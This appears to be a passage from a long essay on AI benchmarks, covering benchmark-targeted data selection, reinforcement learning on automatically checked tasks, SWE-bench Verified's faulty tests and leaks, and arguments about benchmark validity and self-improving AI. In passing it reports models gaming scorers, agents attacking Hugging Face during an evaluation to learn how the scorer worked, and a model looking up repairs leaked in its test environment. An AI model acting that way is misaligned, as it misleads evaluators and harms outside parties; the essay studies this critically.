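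Later research has kept many of the same tests, which help researchers choose both training data and the methods for selecting it. *FastMix* (2026) claims an advantage over two earlier methods of choosing data mixtures because its model averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, against 47.5 and 47.2 for the earlier methods. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses six benchmarks and notes that they largely overlap with those of other recent studies.

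### Ranking pages by their similarity to a benchmark

The Apple study replaced trial and error with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects the web pages that most resemble benchmark questions. To choose the pages, the researchers used the questions that benchmarks supply for training, and they kept the test questions for evaluating the models.

First, they converted more than 14,000 benchmark questions and ten million web pages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. Every question then ranked the pages from nearest to farthest. If question $i$ puts page $j$ in place $r_{ij}$, the page's score is

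$$S_j = \max_i\, v(r_{ij}),$$

where $v$ is larger for better places. A page about why metal feels cold might come third for one science question and nowhere for the rest, and it would still score highly. Finally, the researchers trained a fast classifier to predict which pages would be in the top tenth, applied it to the whole crawl, and kept the best 10% of the text.

A page made the top tenth only if it was among the roughly 200 pages, out of the ten million, nearest to at least one question. Even those pages were only moderately similar to the questions, so they were rarely copies. The results barely changed when the researchers removed overlaps with the test questions, or when they used the test questions themselves as targets.

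The study trained more than 500 models and targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. BETR beat the alternatives on nine of the ten. It matched the average score of the best existing filters using 35% to 55% of the computation. When a training run costs millions, that saving would give a developer a strong reason to use the method.

The researchers then tested the models on 39 other benchmarks. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

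| How the researchers selected pages | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with DataComp-LM's filter, selecting pages to target the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. The result looks more like Holmström and Milgrom's problem of divided effort than Goodhart's law, which the study cites. The model did get better at the ten tasks, but it got worse at others because space in the training set was limited and pages that suited the ten tasks displaced pages that suited the others.

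The size of that loss is uncertain because the other two models both had some advantage on the 39 benchmarks, which may explain part of the two-point gap. The benchmarks come from DataComp-LM's suite, which Li and colleagues used while designing their filter. The model in the last row had the same benchmarks as its target, including their test questions.

Targeting one benchmark at a time had much larger side effects. In smaller training runs, a model trained on pages similar to HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. With MMLU as the target, the MMLU score was 53.0% and the HellaSwag score fell to 50.8%. A model trained with all ten benchmarks as targets scored 48.9% on MMLU and 59.9% on HellaSwag, close to the models trained for each one alone.

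Benchmarks may have less influence on the choice of training text for the largest models. Apple's researchers found that a small training run did best with the top 3% of the text, and estimate that a run with a thousand times the computation would do best with about 30%. A developer who keeps ten times as much of the web can include more pages that are not relevant to any benchmark.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), AI agents selected training data, trained a model, read its scores on a fixed suite of benchmarks and tried again. With small amounts of data, they matched strong selection methods designed by people. But they often raised the score by adjusting details of a rule they already had, and seldom tried a different kind of rule. Agents can keep making such adjustments at little cost, which is likely to make the gaps in a fixed suite matter more.

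### From a coding benchmark to a training task

For pretraining, developers can only select from existing text. Reinforcement learning gives them more freedom, because somebody has to make each task. It has also become a bigger part of training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, describes reinforcement learning from automatically checked rewards as the year's major addition to the way companies build language models. He writes that companies could run this stage for much longer than the short fine-tuning stages that came before, and that it used up computation they had meant for pretraining.

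Most benchmarks also have an automatic check. An invented example shows how little a developer has to change. A free calendar program crashes whenever a user creates a yearly event on 29 February. Somebody reports the bug, and a volunteer fixes it and adds two tests to make sure it stays fixed.

A benchmark maker can turn this history into a test item. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The scoring program then runs the volunteer's two tests, which the old code failed, and 300 older tests, which the old code passed, to check whether the model has broken something else. The model scores 1 if all 302 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

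To train on the same item, the developer lets the model try several times and uses the score as a reward. In one common method, the update for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward compares with the average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts get $A_i = +0.75$ and the failures get $A_i = -0.25$, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This makes saturated tasks useless for training as well as for ranking models.

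A careful developer wouldn't train on the benchmark's own items, but can use the method that built the benchmark to collect thousands of similar tasks from any other project with a public history of faults, repairs and tests. These tasks don't reveal the benchmark's answers. The developer still has to decide which programming languages to include, how long the tasks should be and how the instructions should look. Copying the benchmark's choices settles all of these questions and will probably raise the score most.

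Some tools produce tasks for both evaluation and training. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes one such tool, BenchEvolver (2026), which develops existing solutions into harder coding problems with automatic checks. The paper also lists PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent receives an untuned model and a benchmark and must train the model to do well on that benchmark.

Automatic checks favour some kinds of work over others. A developer can write a program that tests whether a repaired calendar app still crashes, but it is much harder to write one that decides whether the repair is easy to read, or whether the model should have asked the user a question first. Karpathy thinks this is why language models' abilities are so uneven, and why they are strongest in or near subjects where a program can check the answer.

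Training also demands more of the scorer than testing does. A benchmark may score a model once, but training can run the same check thousands of times and reinforces whatever passes, including a patch that handles only the dates in the tests. Karpathy's description of these rewards as "non-gameable" is too generous, because models trained for scores sometimes target the scorer instead of the task. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

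### What is known about closed laboratories

FineWeb, DataComp-LM and Olmo 3 are open projects whose makers say outright that benchmark scores decided what went into the data. Most leading companies publish far less. Penedo and colleagues describe data selection as a closely guarded trade secret, though they report that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also filtered for educational text. *Decouple Searching from Training* reports that many language-model teams choose their mixtures by running large experiments with mid-sized models. Companies that advertise benchmark scores probably also look at them during such experiments, but how much weight they give to each benchmark is unknown.

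The best-known evidence about reinforcement learning comes from statements by experienced researchers. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models seem smarter than their effect on the economy would suggest. Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed that this was puzzling. He said that a model can do very well on hard tests but still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

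Sutskever offered two possible explanations, that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded or that the problem might lie in the choice of tasks. He argued that developers took all the text they could get for pretraining, but have to decide what to train on in reinforcement learning. (FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM suggest that he exaggerates the contrast, since both got better scores by discarding most of their text.) Developers want good results on launch day, so they ask which training tasks would help with the tests. Sutskever thinks they do this "inadvertently".

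Sutskever illustrated the result with an analogy about two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. The analogy explains how a high score and poor judgment can go together, but it assumes the point in dispute. The second student succeeds because of some general talent, and the analogy doesn't show that the first student's practice did any harm.

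Karpathy made a stronger claim a month later. He wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks during 2025 because they are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so developers can train for them directly or generate artificial data that resembles them. He said that teams at the companies "inevitably" build training tasks close to the benchmarks, and added, "Training on the test set is a new art form". In context, this is a joke about practice tasks that closely resemble the test, not an accusation that companies train on the test questions.

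Sutskever and Karpathy know the industry well, but neither named a company or benchmark, or said what share of training tasks was involved. Sutskever introduced his account of company teams with "From what I hear", and Karpathy's "inevitably" sounds like a deduction from incentives. Their remarks make it likely that some closed developers build tasks with benchmarks in mind, but don't show whether a given company does this for one task in a hundred or for half of them. The effects on the finished model could be very different in those two cases.

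### When a benchmark makes a good target

Without benchmarks, developers would usually have to choose data by their own judgement, and DataComp-LM suggests that this judgement is a poor guide. The FineWeb team would have kept the wrong pages if they had trusted their assumption about duplicates. A benchmark's goal is at least public, so other people can criticise it.

Benchmarks can also describe work that people want done. The calendar's users wanted the crash fixed, and a model that has practised on thousands of real faults may well be better at fixing it. Unless its tests are badly wrong, a benchmark made from such faults is a more sensible target than a collection of programming puzzles. It is still incomplete, since a repair can pass every test and be hard to maintain.

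The Apple study's experiments support this defence. Its researchers reasoned that people make benchmarks for tasks they consider useful, so a large and varied set should point to text that is useful in general. They selected training data using the 39 varied benchmarks as targets, then tested their model on the ten standard benchmarks, which they had not used in the selection. It matched or beat models trained on data from existing filters. This result depended on variety, since going from one target to five did not improve performance on the ten, but adding more did.

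*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) found something similar for models that handle images as well as text. Better data selection raised the average score by 15.4 points on 11 benchmarks of the kind the team had tuned for, and by 7.2 points on nine benchmarks that the team hadn't used to design training examples or choose the mixture. All nine improved, so the team's choices clearly helped on more than the benchmarks that guided them. But the two groups contain different tests, so the ratio between the gains doesn't measure how much of the improvement was real.

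By contrast, *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) cites earlier work in which training for a narrow target improved the model on the target task and weakened it elsewhere. The Apple results include both outcomes, depending mainly on how broad the target was. Ten familiar tests were too few to represent general ability, even though they covered science, common sense and trivia. Many studies of data selection use fewer than ten, and the Apple study names some that optimised for only one or two.

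Patel saw two options for reinforcement learning. Developers could keep adding tasks until the set covers good judgment about code as well as competition problems, or they could look for a training method in which practice on one task improves performance on others. The first option is a defence of using benchmarks as targets, provided there are enough of them, but it becomes expensive where no program can check the work.

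Developers can also hold some tests back. *ParetoRSI-Gym* makes agents improve a model in several subjects at once and uses separate benchmarks to check whether the improvement is general. Similarly, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* proposes that researchers who think they have found a property that makes text useful for pretraining should try it on new data, against simpler methods given the same total budget. Researchers could easily check FineWeb's curly-bracket rule this way by training one model with the rule and one without it, then giving both a programming test.

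## Whether gains on a benchmark carry over to other tasks and to real work

Critics of benchmark tuning say that it raises scores faster than the abilities they are meant to measure. Researchers have tested this claim on new sets of images, unrelated benchmarks and real work, and the results depend a good deal on which of these they use.

### Rankings that survive a change of data

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on scientific grounds. He concedes that accuracies don't replicate from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but writes that the ranking of the models largely does. He therefore regards rankings as the main thing benchmarks contribute to science. A ranking is enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two designs is better.

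Results on the new ImageNet photographs described earlier fit this view, but the photographs had the same categories and kind of source as the originals. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set up a much harder test, asking whether researchers would have developed the same image classifiers if the field's main benchmark had been completely different.

ImageNot is a dataset of ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but it was meant to differ from ImageNet in every other way. Its categories are arbitrary, absent from ImageNet and unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. Software chose the pictures from a web crawl by comparing their captions with the definition of each category. Nobody checked the results by hand, so the labels contain more mistakes than ImageNet's.

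Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on these pictures, with the same tuning budget for each. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the newest was from 2022. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

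The nine designs span a decade, and Salaudeen and Hardt picked them because each represented a notable change, so many of the gaps between them are large. Two rivals from the same year would be harder to rank consistently. Salaudeen and Hardt also limit their claim to the use of benchmarks to compare designs, and they warn against extending it to scores as measures of what a model can do.

Other researchers had already found that ImageNet progress carries over less well to practical tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 models trained on ImageNet and carefully tuned them for six image datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. Across all 19, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better. The table shows the results among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, all on a scale from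 0 to 100.

| Task | Points gained per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Labelling protein images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease in diabetics | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.00 |

Models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about three points higher on the protein images, but only a tenth of a point higher on the eye scans.

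Progress can also stop because a task has no room left for improvement. That is probably why it stopped on the satellite images, where nearly all the models scored above 98%. The eye scans still had room for improvement, because the winner of a Kaggle competition had done clearly better on them than these models. Fang and colleagues improved their own results by adding training data and varying the colours and angles of the images. That work would have helped a clinic more than switching to the newest ImageNet design.

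Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the pictures matters. An earlier study had found steady gains on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web, as ImageNot is. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the protein images look nothing like web photographs and showed the largest gain. The safest conclusion is that the early advances on ImageNet helped almost everywhere, while the later ones helped on only some tasks.

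### One factor behind many scores

A language model takes many tests, so researchers can also check whether a high score on one goes with high scores on the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it usually does. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. A simple formula shows the idea:

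$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $g_i$ is the model's general capability. $a_j$ adjusts for how easy the benchmark is, $b_j$ is how strongly its scores respond to capability, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual, the part of the score the other terms don't explain. Epoch AI found that one number per model predicts scores very well, so the residuals are small. It calls the main pattern in the residuals "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

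If a company trained a model hard for AIME and nothing else, the model would do much better on AIME than its other results predict, and $e_{ij}$ would be large. The small values of $e_{ij}$ suggest that inflated scores on single benchmarks are not the main source of differences between models. But some kinds of tuning, such as practice with a common answer format, raise many scores at once, and the calculation would count that as general capability.

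Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These figures seem to contradict the average agreement of 0.52 that Guanhua Zhang and colleagues found, which, as noted earlier, is a problem for anyone choosing a model.

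Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Zhang's team used Kendall's $\tau$, which tends to be lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data. If scores follow bell curves, a $\tau$ of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, which lies between Epoch AI's two figures. By either measure, two benchmarks put roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of model pairs in the same order, which is enough to reveal a common factor.

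Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that some of the correlation also comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Nearly any benchmark would rank a model from 2026 above one from 2023. Buyers normally choose among models released within a few months of each other, where the correlation could be much weaker.

High correlations with tests of other abilities can count against a benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* sets out two requirements for tests of an ability such as mathematical reasoning. The tests should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 meet the first requirement well but the second poorly. A mathematics score mostly measures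 a model's general ability, and a fairly small part of it is specific to mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, because this kind of analysis can only reveal abilities that the tests cover. If all 39 benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers, the common factor will be skill at answering such questions. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general" intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with a narrow range of skills.

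Hardt himself doubts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models. One reason is the uneven practice described earlier. Another is that when many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change which strong model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A is poor. Although A and B haven't changed, A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67 and B takes the lead.

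In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They argue that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise of unknown size, so it is often unclear whether a difference in rank reflects a difference in ability. Hardt now considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's profile of him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

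### Claims about general ability

If arbitrary tests rank models similarly, developers may be tempted to treat the tests as measures of general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no dataset can justify doing so. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the outside world.

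They object most to how benchmark makers choose tasks. A test of language understanding ought to start from some theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's makers presented it as a measure of general language understanding, but they found tasks by informally asking colleagues for ideas. They received 30 proposals and removed those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The eight or nine remaining tasks barely test negation or how context affects meaning, and all are in English. Similarly, ImageNet's makers called it the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world", but 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

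Raji and colleagues also cite Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, on the problem with averaging scores across tasks. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for sorting irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. An average counts a five-point gain the same on every task, even though it can matter far more on some than on others.

ImageNot partly answers this criticism. Its categories are even more arbitrary than ImageNet's, yet it ranks the nine designs in the same order, so a benchmark can identify the better design without being based on a theory of vision. But Raji and colleagues object to broader claims, such as Microsoft's description of a high SuperGLUE score as a milestone on the way to general AI. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful for choosing methods, and a ranking of nine image classifiers doesn't support the broader claims.

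Adding more tasks wouldn't satisfy them, because a larger benchmark still can't cover everything. They want benchmarks for specific jobs in a known setting, and other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, for broader questions. Predicting the shapes of proteins is a good example of a specific job. John Jumper helped create AlphaFold, which makes these predictions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize he shared as the first for benchmark-driven research. Biologists wanted the shapes for their own work, so a better score on the task was already close to a useful result.

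Most benchmarks for language models do not closely resemble real use. Bean and colleagues used keywords and an automatic screening to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Then 29 specialists examined the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Fewer than 10% of these benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two-fifths used at least some artificial tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Almost half of the papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition, as is common for terms like "harmlessness".

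Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The rest lack this check on whether a higher score goes with better work. Their benchmarks may still be good, but a company that cites them has little basis for claiming more than the score. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance.

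The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally, and it ends in 2024. It is a better guide to how researchers build benchmarks than to the few benchmarks that companies use most.

### Faulty tests and leaked repairs in SWE-bench Verified

Software repair is the best area for checking whether benchmark gains carry over to real work, because the tasks come from real projects whose maintainers can judge the result. The most prominent benchmark for it is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after people had checked tasks from an older collection. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task works like the calendar example in the previous section, with the tests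 hidden from the model.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first and then slowed, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed (27.6% of the total) and reported that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected working repairs.

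A test can reject a working repair by checking something that the bug report never mentions. In the calendar example, the user asks only that a yearly event on 29 February stop crashing the program. One programmer might move the event to 28 February in non-leap years, and another might move it to 1 March. If the hidden test accepts only 28 February, the second programmer scores 0 even though the repair works.

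By these figures, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) were faulty. If the tests for those tasks rejected every honest fix, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. The real maximum is somewhat higher, because an honest fix will sometimes meet the hidden requirement by luck. But if a model scored far above 84%, part of its score would probably come from something other than programming skill.

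The obvious possible explanation is that models remember the answers. OpenAI also described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". The projects and their volunteers' repairs are public, and a model that has seen the original repair to the calendar would choose 28 February and pass. Leaked answers therefore help most on tasks with faulty tests, where skill alone isn't enough.

Faulty tests understate a model's ability, while leaks can overstate it, and a score of 80.9% doesn't show which effect is larger. If some models have memorised more than others, their ranking is distorted too.

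Benchmark scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its attempts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The total gain over the preceding six months was 6 points. A better scaffold helps a programmer who uses the same one, but when a company compares two models on different scaffolds, the difference in scores may come from the scaffolds.

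A badly built test environment can also leak answers during the test. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, scored higher than much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the fault. The model had looked up the repairs in that history. Removing benchmark items from the training data would not have prevented this.

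OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew support for it too in July 2026. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". These problems make the scores hard to interpret, but they don't show that models stopped improving at programming, because a faulty test could also have hidden an improvement.

### From passing patches to finished software

METR, the evaluation organisation, took a more direct approach and compared patches that had passed the benchmark with what the projects' maintainers would accept. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the result as almost half of the passing submissions being ones that maintainers would reject. (He calls the benchmark's graders "AI auto-graders", but they are ordinary test programs.)

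A maintainer may have good reason to reject a patch that works. It might duplicate existing code, or handle 29 February as a special case when the program mishandles other dates too. Such flaws would make the calendar code harder for the next person to change. Hidden tests check only the program's current behavior, so they miss most of these problems.

The rejection rate Reed cites doesn't establish his conclusion that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the rate at which maintainers accept patches. Suppose an old model passes 200 of the 500 tasks and maintainers would accept half of its passing patches, or 100. A new model passes 400. If maintainers would still accept half, the number of acceptable patches has doubled to 200, and the benchmark gain reflects a real improvement even though both scores are twice too high. If they would accept only a quarter, the number is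 still 100 despite the higher score. A single rejection rate is consistent with either case, and distinguishing them requires the share of acceptable patches from successive models.

The comparison also treats the model's patch as final. Maintainers send back many patches written by people too, and the author then revises them. A model that could fix its patch after one review comment would be more useful than the rejection rate suggests. But the reviewer would still have to spend time reading the patch and writing the comment, and the benchmark doesn't count that time.

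Even a real gain in repairing code can have a modest effect on how much software people finish. If a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and talking to users, an assistant that halves the writing time saves 5 hours. The same work then takes 35 hours, so output can rise by about 14%. The model would have delivered the improvement its benchmark score indicated, but only on a quarter of the job, so a company that expected output to double would be wrong to dismiss the score. Output would rise by less than 14% if the assistant also produced more patches that somebody had to review and reject.

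A study that measures only how much code programmers write will tend to find larger effects of AI than one that measures finished products. Neither result alone shows whether a benchmark was accurate. For that, researchers would have to compare how well a model handles tasks in a company with how well it handles the same kind of tasks on the test.

### Reed's argument about AI that improves itself

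Reed uses the SWE-bench result to argue that an AI improving itself against benchmarks, cut off from the rest of the economy, would only appear to approach superintelligence. Its scores would rise, but the gains would not hold outside the laboratory. He is responding to the many people in the AI industry who expect that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and that each generation will build a better successor. According to Reed, the AI 2027 scenario claims that fully automated programming would lead within a year to systems better than the best people at every cognitive task.

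Reed's essay, which he introduces with a warning about "bombastic claims", assumes that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He sees no sign that AI systems acquire a single general ability that works for everything. He points to companies that sell reinforcement-learning environments. One such company says an engineer spends a week building a task to correct a single observed weakness. The best reply is that practice on one task helps somewhat with others. In the data-selection studies described in the previous section, models improved on benchmarks that weren't used to choose their training data. Epoch AI's common factor is weaker evidence for this, since companies train their models on many subjects at once, which could also make all the scores rise together. Both findings concern only gains on tests, so they don't show that practice at programming would help a model run a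 large company, which is one of Reed's examples.

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. There is no public archive of how people closed investment deals, for example. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A defender of rapid progress can reply that companies already sell their models to businesses and can learn from what customers do with them, if the customers agree to share the data. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from using its own models for programming and for some legal and marketing work. His isolated laboratory is therefore an extreme case, and the argument is weaker for a company with millions of users.

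Reed argues that better learning methods would not solve the problem, because a system that needs a thousandth of the usual data still learns nothing if there is no data. But some relevant data usually exists. A new manager who has never done that particular job brings related knowledge and learns the rest in a few months. An AI system might likewise need only to learn very quickly once it starts work. Reed answers that researchers couldn't perfect such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. They could still make a start by developing the method on some subjects and measuring how fast it learns others that they had held back. It would remain uncertain whether the method carries over to work unlike anything in the laboratory.

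He also denies that simulations can replace experience. One of his two reasons is that an AI system can't tell whether it has improved at a task if its only evidence is an imperfect test, and here he cites the rejected patches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers a possible reply in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He grants that every benchmark has flaws of its own and relies on the trend across many benchmarks. This works if the flaws are unrelated, because errors in different directions tend to cancel, but not for a flaw that most benchmarks share, such as giving credit only for what a program can check. Another reply is that an imperfect test can still guide real improvement, as it would if maintainers accepted the same share of passing patches from every model.

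Reed's other reason concerns markets. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people reveal what they want only by choosing, so a simulator can't contain preferences that don't exist yet. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks planning a strategy that collapses within minutes once he faces real opponents. The analogy is weaker than the argument, because the game's rules are known. A program could practice by playing against copies of itself thousands of times, which is how AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. Nobody knows the rules that will decide whether customers like a new product, so Reed's point is strong for products. It is weaker for problems like proving a theorem, where nobody's preferences affect the answer. His own example of curing Alzheimer's disease falls between the two, because customers' tastes don't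 determine whether a drug works, but researchers still have to try it on patients.

From these premises Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until AI systems work throughout the economy, which he expects to be slow and expensive. Someone could accept every premise and still dispute how slow it will be, because the wait for results varies by field. A company can learn within hours whether a new web page sells more shoes, while a trial of an Alzheimer's drug takes years. Reed acknowledges that developers could also set up their own businesses to collect data, but he thinks that would take a long time too. If he is right about the need for real experience, progress should be faster in fields where results come back sooner, even if benchmark scores rise at the same rate in the others.

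## How benchmarks steer what researchers work on

A benchmark can affect which problem a researcher chooses, such as repairing software instead of explaining a diagnosis, and which method they try. This influence, called agenda-setting, takes effect before the researcher has any results. It could hold AI back by drawing researchers away from other problems and methods, even if every benchmark gain carried over to real work.

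Benchmarks influence research partly through peer review. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result (the best score so far on a benchmark) gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues, though it wasn't enough by itself. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers also mistake size and complexity for depth, and calls the result a "complexity premium". A small experiment that isolates why a method works looks less serious than a large system with a higher score, so researchers without much computing power struggle to get noticed.

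Funders often can't judge a method, but they can see whether its score improves. Elham Tabassi, an official at the standards institute NIST, told Koch and Peterson that technology advances when money arrives, and that attracting it requires a clear application, a clear market and a clearly stated challenge, the last of which a benchmark supplies. A project on why large neural networks learn as well as they do may have no score to show a funder after a year.

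Benchmarks also make some questions much easier to study than others. A researcher with a new image classifier can download a test, run it and compare the result with dozens of published scores. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's explanations help doctors make better decisions has to recruit doctors, devise a measure and persuade reviewers to accept it.

Older methods also benefit from years of work on their settings, training recipes and software, as Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026). Researchers proposing a new method have to redo much of this work to make it comparable. Suppose an established method scores 76%, with six of those points coming from a decade of tuning, and a new method scores 74% after a month, with one point from tuning. With equal tuning the new method might reach 79%, but the published comparison puts it two points behind.

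The choice of tasks can make a benchmark's winner partly a matter of luck, an effect Dehghani and colleagues named the "benchmark lottery" in 2021. Suppose method A beats method B on three of five equally important tasks, and a benchmark maker picks three of the five. There are ten possible benchmarks, and A wins most of the tasks in seven of them and B in the other three. If the maker picks one of those three, other researchers will build on B and tune it further, and B will have an advantage in the next comparison.

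### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture". The comparison is with farming, where a single crop can be very productive but leaves no room for others. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Benchmarking narrowed the field's values to predictive accuracy, or how often a system gets the right answer on new data.
2. The surest way to raise accuracy was scale, meaning bigger neural networks trained on more data with more computing power.
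3. As researchers pursued scale, rival approaches declined.

The range of qualities that researchers valued in a method narrowed slowly. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers that assessed methods theoretically and psychologically as well as by experiment. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned most from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. The leading theories of the 1990s also weighed accuracy against things such as computing time or the simplicity of a model.

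Several kinds of model flourished in those years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose workings people can inspect, were popular until the early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible gap, took over in the mid-1990s. Benchmarking can't have produced a monoculture by itself, because this variety lasted for about 25 years after DARPA's first speech contest. Koch and Peterson accept this. They think that theory and peer review preserved values other than benchmark performance, and that small datasets and slow computers kept the rival methods close in accuracy.

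That balance ended with the ImageNet contest of 2012. Neural networks could exploit graphics processors and huge datasets more fully than other methods could. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance". Intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable, but a larger model was sure to bring some improvement.

Researchers gained accuracy partly by sacrificing understanding. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied angrily that abandoning methods that work because no theory explains them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. AlphaFold lends some support to both views. It predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but Koch and Peterson point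 out that biologists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold. That may not matter to a drug developer who needs only the shape.

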